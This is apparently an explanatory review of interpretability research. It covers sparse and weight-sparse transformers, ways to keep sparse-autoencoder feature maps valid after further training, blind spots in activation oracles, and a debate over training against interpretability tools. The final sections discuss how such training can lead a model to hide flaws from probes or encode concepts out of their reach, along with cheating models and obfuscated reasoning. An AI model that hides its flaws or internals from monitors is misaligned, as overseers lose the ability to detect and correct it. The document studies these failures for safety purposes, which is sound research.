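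Some findings had better support. In a one-layer network, researchers can calculate a neuron's effect on the output directly from the weights. One neuron fired on base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits, and made tokens typical of such strings more likely. The group also understood many neurons in the earliest layers of larger networks, where it had previously made almost no progress.

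### Adding an SAE's loss to the model's training

A more direct approach is to train the model and its SAEs together. Lai and Heimersheim (2025), in *SAE Regularization Produces More Interpretable Models*, did this with a tiny four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations, which learned to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They placed SAEs before and after every layer and added the SAEs' reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties to the model's usual loss. They measured each reconstruction error relative to the length of the activations, since otherwise the model could have lowered the error by shrinking them.

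They then trained new SAEs on the finished models and compared them with SAEs for models trained in the usual way. With about 50 latents active at a time, replacing activations with the SAE's output generally harmed performance less in the specially trained models, though in layer 3 it sometimes harmed performance more. The specially trained models also had slightly lower loss, perhaps because the extra terms reduced overfitting to a small dataset, although the researchers say that a stronger penalty would start to harm performance.

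Using new SAEs showed that the model itself had changed, and not just that the original SAEs had adapted to it. But the new SAEs were the same kind of tool as the originals, and Lai and Heimersheim scored them by sparsity and the rise in the model's loss, which are closely related to what the training optimised. They acknowledge that a model could improve these scores by packing several features into each latent. They saw no evidence of this while working with the latents, but did not formally test for it.

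They also did not test whether the model had moved content into parts of the activations that the SAEs don't reconstruct. If activations have a length of 10 and a concept contributes a vector of length 0.1, leaving out that vector increases the SAE's squared error by only 0.01, or 0.01% of the activation's squared length. Later layers could still amplify the vector with large weights, much as LayerNorm amplifies small SoLU activations. If the concept is rare, omitting it would also have little effect on the average rise in loss. Researchers could look for this missing content by training probes on the reconstruction error, as the membership inference study did for traces of fine-tuning data.

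SAE regularization of this kind takes a lot of compute because the model and the SAEs have to learn at the same time. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that the researchers estimate is about ten million times faster. They insert an already trained SAE into an already trained model, then train small additions to the model's weights until its outputs are close to the original model's again. The combination of model and SAE improved on a range of SAE benchmarks. If the SAE replaces the whole residual stream at its layer and stays in place, later layers can't use anything it fails to reconstruct. Even then, a good fit between the model and the SAE doesn't guarantee that the SAE's latents keep their meaning.

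### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead constrained the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of activations to be nonzero.

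A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over the whole layer. To measure the benefit, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text in a program should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest *circuit*, a set of connected parts that can do the task while every other part is frozen at its average activation. At equal task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

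The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type to the end of the string. A different circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all earlier tokens. This suggested that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result supports the explanation better than the circuit's size does, because the prediction concerned the whole model and inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

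Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, sparser models had smaller circuits but predicted text less well, while larger models improved on both counts. The researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect sparse models to match the best dense ones in ability. In *The Difference Between Activation Sparsity, Circuit Sparsity, and Weight Sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the extra computation a "terrible cost" and says that having to train special models is a downside.

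For this reason, Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test on a different task. A bridge learns to translate the activations of one snapshot of the dense model, so further training of that model could make the bridge outdated, just as it could an SAE.

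### Small circuits and single weights

The search for small circuits can find mechanisms that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten parts.

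Parts also changed their roles. One part responded to female names in a circuit but to male names in the complete model. In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" in sentences with two names. When both names had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. Drori set the removed parts to zero and suggests that setting them to their averages might have given more faithful circuits. The results are evidence against the search method, but they do not show that weight-sparse training itself fails.

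A more independent test looks at individual weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. The program passed if restoring the weight at the places it selected undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. It also had to select no more than half of all places, to rule out programs that selected all of them.

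| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, across ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, 9.6% against 1.5%, because they share an architecture and training texts. Neither model's training used the test, so the result is good evidence that weight sparsity improves readability. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models had no reliable short description.

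### Allowing only a few active neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and applied the TopK rule from SAEs to the model's own neurons. At most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feedforward layer were active on any token, and the rest were exactly zero. This prevented features from passing through in small activations that a later step amplifies, which SoLU allowed. The constraint does not cover the attention heads, which could still carry features in a form that is hard to read.

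The researchers tested 100 random neurons from the sparse model with the same kind of automatic labelling test that Karvonen and colleagues use for SAE latents, with GPT-4o-mini as the labeller. The labeller's predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed feedforward layers eight times as wide as the dense model's to reach that loss. A dense model as wide as the sparse one scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from sparsity.

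This model also allows a rare check on SAEs, because researchers know which vectors each layer adds together. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with as many latents as the layer had neurons and eight active at a time. On average, the closest latent direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with a neuron's true vector. A *transcoder*, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. An SAE can therefore learn directions rather different from those of a network's neurons, even when the neurons are individually interpretable.

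Language models may have usable neurons even without special training. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feedforward neurons are already as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as SAE latents. Sparse circuits do not mean that each neuron has a single meaning, but a comparison between specially trained and ordinary networks should include circuits traced directly through the ordinary network's neurons.

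### Further training without the constraint

Elhage and colleagues, Lai and Heimersheim, and Gao and colleagues do not report removing the constraint from a finished model, training the model further and measuring its readability again, so it is unknown how long the benefit would last. This probably depends on whether the constraint is part of the network or only part of its training.

SoLU and TopK are part of the network, so ordinary fine-tuning would leave them in place. Neurons also keep their positions, so a researcher could compare the same neuron before and after fine-tuning without training a second dictionary. The neuron's meaning might still change, as an SAE latent's can.

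Once developers drop an SAE penalty from the training objective, nothing pushes the model to keep its activations easy for an SAE to reconstruct. Light fine-tuning might still change little, since SAEs trained beforehand often fit well afterwards.

Weight sparsity looks more fragile. If developers stop setting small weights to zero, ordinary training can change every weight. Suppose a neuron receives 1,000 independent inputs of equal variance, four through weights of size 1 and the other 996 through weights of zero. If further training gives each zero weight a size of 0.02, together they add a signal about a third as large as the original (0.02 × √996 ≈ 0.63, compared with √4 = 2). At a size of about 0.06, the two signals are equally large, and a researcher who looked only at the four large weights would miss half of the variance in the neuron's input.

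Even keeping the constraint may not fully protect readability. Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved their models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. In the Sparse Transformer, the training procedure gives new random weights every 1,000 steps to any neuron that fires on fewer than one token in 200,000. If developers kept this rule during further training on different texts, it could erase what a neuron had learned about a rare but important concept.

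Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate one of their sparse layers. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse ones. This shows that a network can learn from a readable layer without becoming readable itself, though it differs from further training because the dense layer was new and more compressed. They have released 35 models with different widths and levels of sparsity, including snapshots from every tenth of training. Someone could continue training these with and without the TopK rule and check whether the old descriptions still predict when each neuron fires.

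## Bringing an old feature map up to date

Researchers can update, without starting over, a feature map that no longer fits a later snapshot of the model. They can keep the old SAE and correct its labels, fine-tune it on the later model, carry it over with a learned map between the two activation spaces, or train a new SAE and match its latents to the old ones.

| Method | Data | Cost | What happens to the old labels |
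|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old SAE | Texts for testing | Only the tests | Each stays with its latent but may be wrong |
| Fine-tune the old SAE | Activations from the later model | Often a small fraction of full training | Each latent keeps its number but may change its meaning |
| Carry the SAE over | Activations from both models on the same texts | About 1% of full training for the map, plus fine-tuning | Each latent keeps its number but may change its meaning |
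| Train a new SAE | Activations from the later model, often for billions of tokens | Full training | Lost unless the latent has a match |

### Keeping or fine-tuning the old SAE

The old SAE is worth keeping even if a newer one replaces it. Chopra points out that a frozen SAE can't adapt, so it remains a fixed baseline for measuring changes in the model.

To fine-tune an SAE, researchers run texts through the later model, start from the old SAE's weights, and continue the usual training on the new activations. This can take very little data, as the short repair of Mistral's base SAE showed. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* applies the same method to a series of pretraining checkpoints. Each checkpoint's SAE starts from the previous one and needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. But a latent's meaning may change even though its number stays the same. In a sample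 of 256 latents, some went on responding to the same token, while others switched to a different token or to a broader concept. The series began with a randomly initialised model, so fine-tuning a finished model would probably change fewer meanings.

Published SAEs may need to be rescaled before fine-tuning. Google trained its Gemma Scope SAEs on activations divided by a constant C, which made their average squared length 1, and built C into the SAEs' weights before release. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes removing C from the weights before fine-tuning and restoring it afterwards. If C stayed in the weights during fine-tuning, settings such as the sparsity penalty would have a different effect from the one Google intended. The released SAEs don't come with C, but researchers can estimate it from the lengths of the original model's activations.

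Fine-tuning can restore an SAE's reconstruction without restoring the usefulness of its individual latents. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations, each on text written by the previous generation. A control model received the same amount of training on real text. On Pythia, the original SAE's performance fell further below its performance on the control with each generation. Fine-tuning the SAE closed most of the gap in reconstruction, and classifiers that read all of its latents also recovered. But classifiers that read only the best one, two or five latents stayed less accurate than in the control, which suggests that the information was still present and spread across more latents. On Gemma, the results varied between layers and measures.

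A simplified SAE without a sparsity penalty shows how this can happen. Suppose its two latents have activations of (2, 0) for French and (0, 2) for computer code. If fine-tuning rotates both latents' directions by 45 degrees within the same plane, the activations could become (1.41, −1.41) for French and (1.41, 1.41) for code. The reconstruction is equally good, and the two latents together still separate French from code, but the first latent alone no longer does. A real SAE's sparsity penalty discourages such a rotation, and Gupte and colleagues offer the argument only as a reason why latents might become less useful. Their models also changed more than fine-tuned models usually do. By the fifth generation, Pythia's loss on real text was 0.75 higher than the control's.

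### Carrying an SAE over with an affine map

An affine map multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used such maps to transfer SAEs, probes and steering vectors between a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

1. They ran the same web texts through both models and saved the activations at two layers that represent the texts in similar ways.
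2. They trained one map from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, Mx + m, and another in the opposite direction, Nx + n. The loss was the squared error of both maps, plus a penalty if an activation did not return to its starting point after passing through both.
3. They combined the maps with the smaller model's SAE, whose encoder is σ(Ex + a) and whose decoder is Dz + b. The result is an SAE for the larger model with

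   E′ = EM, a′ = Em + a, D′ = ND, b′ = Nb + n

4. They trained this SAE further on the larger model's activations.

The formulas follow from translating an activation into the smaller model's space, applying the old SAE there, and translating the output back. Every latent keeps its number, so its label can be reused.

Without the further training in step 4, the transferred SAEs performed poorly. Variance explained fell from 83% on the smaller model to 48% on the larger one for a Pythia pair, from 89% to 61% for GPT-2, and from 79% to 58% for Gemma 2. But they were a good starting point. On the larger Pythia model, an SAE that started from the transferred weights needed 30% to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random weights. The headline saving of 50% is the upper end of this range, and it accounts for the computation used to train the maps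 (about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, compared with 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for a full SAE) but not the computation used to produce the activations. For small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than it saved. Latents that never fired in the old SAE also tended to stay inactive in the new one.

A linear probe is easier to transfer. Researchers map the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space and apply the old probe there. Across eight classification tasks, probes that used the whole activation did about as well on average as probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few SAE latents did worse, especially on programming and human languages, but retraining them on the same latents recovered nearly all of the accuracy.

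To transfer a steering vector, the researchers multiplied it by N, rescaled it to length one, and measured again how strongly to apply it. They tested vectors that make Gemma answer English prompts in another language. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter model answered in the intended language.

| Language | Vector computed on this model | Vector from the 2-billion-parameter model |
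|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. The French row shows that the larger model's own vector was sometimes a bad standard of comparison.

Chen and colleagues also compared kinds of SAE latents. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, such as changing a list of fruit to a list of pets. They classed latents that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, whereas semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is noisy, but the result suggests that transfer could be good on average even when a specific concept, such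 as a particular kind of weapon, is lost.

### From model sizes to snapshots

All these results concern models of different sizes. The method might also work between two snapshots of one model, but this would need testing. The smaller model's SAE reconstructed the larger model's activations poorly, partly because it could use only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Two snapshots normally have the same number of dimensions, so they should avoid this problem.

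However, an affine map moves the whole space at once. Take the invented SAE with "French" along (1, 0), "computer code" along (0, 1) and "legal text" along (0.6, 0.8). If further training rotates the whole plane so that French moves to (0.6, 0.8), the map takes a French activation of (1.2, 1.6) back to (2, 0), and "French" reads 2.0 again. Suppose instead that French and code stay in place and only legal text moves, to (0.8, 0.6). Any affine map that leaves all French and code activations in place leaves the whole plane in place, so it can't bring legal text back. Real SAEs have far more latents than dimensions and face the same limit, so if fine-tuning moves a few concepts independently, the map won't bring them back.

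The choice of texts used to train the map matters too. Transfer was weaker when Chen and colleagues steered chat models to follow formatting instructions. They suspect this was because the maps' training texts lacked the special markers that separate turns in a conversation. A map from a base model to its chat version should therefore be trained partly on conversations. Researchers should also check that the map works better than applying the old SAE directly to the unmapped activations, since otherwise it isn't worth training.

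### Training a new SAE and matching latents

A new SAE can represent concepts that the old one lacks, but its latents come in a new order and without labels. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists several ways to match latents, including pairing each latent with the one whose direction is most similar and choosing the set of one-to-one pairs with the highest total similarity. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses the one-to-one method to match latents by their activity at successive checkpoints, and accepts a pair if the correlation is at least 0.5. At 0.5, one latent's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's, so copying the label without testing it would be risky. A stricter threshold would leave more latents unmatched, and changing only the SAE's random seed already leaves many without a match.

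Training the new SAE on less data can make matching harder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs can work well with substantially less data than researchers usually use, but that more data continues to increase the number of latents that reappear one-to-one.

An old latent may also correspond to a group of new ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests this on attribution graphs, which show how latents influence one another and the output. It uses two SAEs that differ only in their random seed and tries to rebuild one SAE's graph from the other's latents. Matching latents one to one scored 0.22, while describing each latent as a combination of up to 32 latents from the other SAE scored 0.57. Such combinations preserve more of an old finding, but 32 latents are much harder to label and monitor than one.

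A crosscoder learns both models' latents together, so they don't need to be matched. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows a drawback of a similar solution for the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into word scores. An SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones, and separate SAEs for each checkpoint needed many more active latents. A shared dictionary worked throughout training and kept the same latent numbering, but it required a separate encoder and decoder for every checkpoint.

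Researchers can also transfer labels to a new model without training a new SAE. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) ran the same 500,000 texts through a model with a labelled SAE and a model without one, then fitted a rotation between the SAE's latents and the second model's activations. Given a label such as "chess", the method ranks the second model's neurons by how closely they correspond to it. In examples from three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, the top neurons responded to chess, and the researchers estimate that the method costs 10 to 100 times less than interpreting each model separately. But some neuron will rank first even if the later model has lost the concept, so researchers still need to read the texts on which that neuron fires.

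### Blind spots in activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle was worse at reading a fine-tuned model after being trained on that model's activations.

They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The five secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained oracles on the activations of the original model and of the fine-tuned copies, and asked each oracle for the secret word. These results are for copies that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on the game.

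| The oracle's training activations came from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The blind spot depended on what the oracle had been trained on. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a probability of 0.011, compared with 0.060 from the original oracle. The probability for "moon" fell proportionally less, from 0.320 to 0.239. Every oracle did worse with copies that refused to give hints, and the differences were smaller.

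The information seems to reach the affected oracles. A linear probe on their activations identified the secret word about 93% of the time when the model was giving hints, compared with 20% for guessing. The probe may partly have been identifying the individual fine-tuned models, since its training and test data included examples from the same models. Stronger evidence is that removing the changes oracle training had made to layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the correct word by a factor of 1.5 to 3. The oracles' confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. In one set of examples, the "leaf" oracle gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.86 and the correct word 0.28.

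Bersia and Gaintseva locate the failure but do not fully explain it. The oracle may learn to ignore the secret word's trace because the trace is present in nearly all the training activations while the training questions concern other things. An updated SAE could miss a concept for a similar reason. If further training adds the same vector to every activation, the SAE can absorb that vector in its fixed offset b, and no latent has to represent it.

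The experiments cover one model and five words in an artificial game, so they don't show how common such blind spots are, but they do give a good reason to test every updated reader on questions with known answers. The tests have to include the concept that matters, because an oracle with a blind spot for "leaf" may read "moon" well. If researchers don't know what the later model might have learned, they can plant known concepts in copies of it and check whether a reader updated on each copy finds them. Keeping the old reader for comparison is also worthwhile, since the oracle that was never updated did best here.

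### Checking one latent after an update

Suppose a model's SAE has a latent labelled "dose of a medicine", and developers then train the model further as a health assistant. A researcher collects 1,000 passages, half mentioning a dose and half mentioning other quantities, such as 200 grams of flour. The check has six steps.

1. **Use the same inputs.** Run the passages through both snapshots in the same format, so that any difference comes from the weights.
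2. **Measure reconstruction.** Compute variance explained separately for passages with the concept and for ordinary text, because an overall average can hide a rare concept.
3. **Measure firing overlap.** Divide the number of passages on which the latent fires in both snapshots by the number on which it fires in at least one. Compare the result with other latents that fire about as often, since some turnover is normal.
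4. **Test the label on fresh text.** Use the old label to predict where the latent fires in new passages, including the kind of text the later model will process.
5. **Test steering.** Add the same multiple of the latent's direction in both snapshots, on the same prompts, and use a random direction of equal length as a control.
6. **Refit a probe.** Fit a new linear probe on some of the labelled passages and test it on the others, alongside the original probe. If the new one fails, try a nonlinear probe.

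Reconstruction and firing overlap need separate tests because one can change much more than the other. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, the overlap between the latents active before training and those active after it fell from 1 to 0.716, while the unexplained share of the variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539.

These are the invented results for the "dose" latent, using the unchanged SAE on both snapshots.

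| Check | Earlier snapshot | Later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, ordinary text | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Variance explained, passages with a dose | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Latent fires on passages with a dose | 460 of 500 | 280 of 500 |
| Latent fires on other passages | 20 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
| Label predicts firing correctly, fresh text | 187 of 200 | 152 of 200 |
| Answers that mention a dose after steering (4% without) | 31% | 15% |
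| Original probe, AUROC | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Refitted probe, AUROC | – | 0.97 |

The latent fires on 280 passages in both snapshots and on 500 in at least one, so the overlap is 0.56. If similar latents typically have an overlap of 0.85, this one has changed unusually much. Its label still fits, because 280 of the 300 passages on which it now fires mention a dose, but it misses nearly half of the doses. Lowering its threshold probably wouldn't be enough, since the original probe's AUROC also fell. The refitted probe works as well as the original one used to, so the later model still represents doses linearly, but partly along a new direction.

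Given these results, the researcher should fine-tune the SAE and repeat the checks. If the fine-tuned latent fires on 455 of the 500 passages with a dose and on 22 others, and steering along its new direction produces a dose in 29% of answers, the researcher can keep the label. If reconstruction recovers but the latent still misses many doses, the concept might now be spread over several latents, as in Gupte and colleagues' experiments, and the researcher would have to find and label all of them.

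Other results would call for other repairs.

| Result | Likely reason | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| All checks stay close to their old values | The latent still fits | Keep the SAE and the label |
| The latent fires less, but the original probe ranks passages as well as before | Readings have become smaller | Lower the latent's threshold |
| The latent fires mostly on unrelated passages | It now responds to something else | Write a new label and look for the old concept elsewhere |
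| Many latents fail, but refitted linear probes work | Much of the space may have moved together | Try an affine map, then fine-tune |
| Only a nonlinear probe works | Nonlinear encoding | Use that probe, and look for latents that combine the concept with others |
| No probe works | This layer may have lost the concept | Withdraw the label and test other layers |
| Firing and label hold, but steering fails | Later layers may respond differently | Use the latent to detect the concept, not to explain behaviour |
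| Known latents hold, but reconstruction gets worse | The model may represent something new | Train a crosscoder or a new SAE |

Refitting a probe after training has finished can't affect the model. But if developers use the refitted probe to guide more training, frequent refitting may encourage nonlinear encoding, so they should also repeat the nonlinear test.

Researchers can automate the first four steps for a whole dictionary if they use existing labels to select the passages. Steering tests and refitted probes need suitable prompts and labelled examples for each concept, so they are best reserved for latents that someone relies on, such as those used in an alarm or cited in a published claim about the model.

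## Whether interpretability tools should be used in training

Checking or relabelling a latent does not change the model, but developers can also use interpretability tools to train it, for example by penalising internal signs of dishonesty. Researchers disagree about whether developers should do this, because a tool used to train a model may no longer be reliable for checking it.

### The case for keeping the tools for auditing

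The argument against using interpretability tools in training has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Tests of a model's outputs can't cover every situation, so developers also need tools that read its internals.
2. A clean reading is evidence that a model is sound only if the tool would probably have given a different reading for a flawed one.
3. Training on the reading rewards any change that makes it clean, including changes that hide a flaw from the tool.
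4. After such training, a clean reading is likely whether or not the model has the flaw.
5. Developers should therefore keep the tools they need for auditing out of training.

Suppose 30% of models trained in a certain way have a hidden flaw, and a tool gives a clean reading for 95% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. A model with a clean reading has about a 4% chance of being flawed. Developers then use the tool's readings in training, after which it gives a clean reading for 98% of sound models and 90% of flawed ones. If 30% of models still have the flaw, a model with a clean reading has about a 28% chance of being flawed. But the training may have removed most of the flaws. If only 3% of models still have one, the models are much safer, but the developers can't tell which case they are in because nearly all readings are clean in both.

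Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, concluded in 2022, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" (quoted in Byrnes, 2026, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*). His full statement is more qualified. He wrote that such training works partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect, but he did not say how much it does of each.

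Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, saying that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on the method that produced it or on a technique for analysing that method. His reason is that developers need the technique to find out when the model misbehaves.

The harmfulness experiment by Fel and colleagues supports the third premise, because training with gradients passed through the probe degraded the original probe's performance far more than it reduced harmful answers. Refitted probes could still detect harmfulness, but refitting requires labelled examples, which someone looking for an unknown flaw does not have.

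An interpretability tool can stop working even if it is kept out of training. Ordinary fine-tuning can make an SAE outdated, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training only on outputs can make a model's written reasoning less informative.

### Tools that stay accurate under training

The fourth premise would be false for a tool that stayed accurate even when developers used its output in training. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, called this property *robust-to-training transparency* in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). In his example, a model cares about gold coins, and developers penalise it whenever their tool indicates this. If the tool is robust to training, the model can't end up looking indifferent to the coins while still caring about them.

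Hubinger also distinguished *best-case* transparency, understanding a chosen part of a model, from *worst-case* transparency, being able to tell whether a property exists anywhere in it. He wrote in 2022 that progress on even the best-case version of robust-to-training transparency was "essentially nonexistent". He expected progress to require a better understanding of training. If researchers know why training changed a particular weight, they can tell whether the change made the model more readable or exploited a weakness in the tool.

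There has been some progress since then. When Fel and colleagues computed the penalty on a frozen copy of the model, the original harm probe survived, though they tested only one concept this way. In their Countdown experiment, passing gradients through the probe made the original probe unreliable, even though the model really had stopped cheating. This shows that a tool can fail Hubinger's test without producing his gold-coin outcome.

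The worst-case version is much harder. *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata's estimate that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. Google DeepMind interpretability researcher Neel Nanda objects that a complete picture will still be hard to guarantee, since a neuron with a harmless main meaning could play a different role in combination with others. Training with a penalty could lead a model to use these combinations.

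### Selecting among finished models

A compromise is to train a model without the tool, examine the finished model with it, and discard any model that fails. This applies much weaker optimisation pressure than using the tool in the training objective. Choosing one of eight models conveys at most as much information as three yes-or-no answers (2³ = 8), whereas a penalty in the objective can influence every weight in each of thousands of updates.

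Repeated selection is harmless in the simplest case. Suppose 20% of independently trained models have a flaw, and the tool catches 90% of these and never rejects a sound model. A model that passes has about a 2.4% chance (0.02/0.82) of having a flaw, whether it is the first model the developers try or the tenth.

When a model fails a test, developers rarely repeat the same training. They change the data or the rewards and keep the changes that help models pass. These changes may make flaws rarer or harder to detect.

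| Training method | Models with a flaw | Flawed models the tool catches | Models rejected | Passing models with a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 90% | 18% | 2.4% |
| Change that makes flaws rarer | 2% | 90% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Change that makes flaws harder to detect | 18% | 10% | 1.8% | 16.5% |

Both changes reduce rejections from 18% to 1.8%, so developers who look only at the rejection rate can't tell them apart. After enough rounds, selection could therefore have the same effect as training on the tool. Discarding a large model is also very expensive, so developers have a reason to look for changes that make the next one pass.

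The closest evidence comes from experiments that discarded individual answers rather than whole models. It suggests that weaker optimisation pressure is safer but less effective. In the study by Wong and colleagues, discarding flagged answers left the representations in place but did not reliably stop the cheating in Countdown.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a different compromise that lets developers train on interpretability tools only after all capabilities training has finished. They would evaluate the snapshot from before this last stage, publish it alongside the final model, and trust the final model no more than the snapshot. The tools remain an independent check on the snapshot because it wasn't trained on them, but evaluating it can't reveal problems that the last stage introduces.

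### Nanda's case for research

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda (2026) argues that researchers should find out how well these methods work before ruling them out. All training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to accept outputs as a proxy but reject internals. Internals may even be the better proxy for some goals, such as making a model act for the right reasons and not just because it has recognised a test.

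The argument for keeping interpretability tools out of training seems to apply to ratings of outputs too. If a human grader rewards answers that look good, training can favour answers that only look good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reports that another researcher, John Wentworth, accepts this and objects to training on human ratings as well. The essay itself is more permissive, arguing that training on such proxies has worked fairly well for current models and that developers should decide which to train on and which to reserve for evaluation.

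Besides using a probe's score, Nanda considers changing activations directly during training, for example by adding a steering vector. He expects the risk of any such method to depend on whether the model can do well on the task without defeating the penalty. If it can't, the penalty has to be extremely robust. If it can do well by behaving as intended, the penalty only has to be harder to defeat than the intended behaviour is to learn. This claim fits the contrast between Countdown, where honest play could earn full points, and the harder programming problems of Wong and colleagues, although the two studies differed in other ways.

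He also thinks that after a model is trained against a fixed probe, researchers will probably still be able to fit a new one. The refitted probes in Fel and colleagues' language-model experiments support this. One commenter guessed that using a probe's score only as a reward would be worse, because the model might learn to avoid many probes at once. The Countdown results show no sign of this, at least in a small model.

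Nanda is more worried about refitting the probe during training, for example every 100 steps, because this puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any such probe. A commenter replied that Nanda had not explained why the risk should grow with each refit. If a concept has moved to a new linear direction once, it may do so again, and each round would be no more dangerous than the one before.

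But Nanda's conclusion does not depend on the risk per round growing. Suppose each round has an independent 2% chance of moving the concept into a form that no linear probe can read. After 50 rounds, or 5,000 steps in Nanda's example, the chance of this happening at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The evidence on whether frequent updates encourage nonlinear encoding is mixed. Frequent recalculation favoured it in toy networks, but frequent refitting did not in the harmfulness experiments.

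Other commenters proposed refitting the probe at every step and differentiating through the fitting procedure. The model then could not lower the penalty by moving the concept to a new direction, because the probe would follow it. The commenter who described this in most detail acknowledged that the model might still switch to a nonlinear encoding.

### Held-out detectors and the burden of proof

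The most detailed objection to Nanda's essay is that developers who train on internals may be unable to tell whether bad behaviour is gone or just hidden. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can check the activations. But if they train on the activations, they have nothing else to check.

Nanda replied that "interpretability" covers more than one detector. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and if probing for one concept fails, other concepts may remain readable. Fel and colleagues' concept erasure experiment with bird images supports the point about nonlinear probes, but whoever trains the probe has to know which concept to look for and have examples of it.

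Nanda also questions how much developers would lose. He says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and that researchers have hardly shown model internals to be useful for anything important except detecting misuse. The OpenAI study of the "toxic persona" latent is at least a partial counterexample, because in some cases the latent's activity rose before sampled answers showed a problem.

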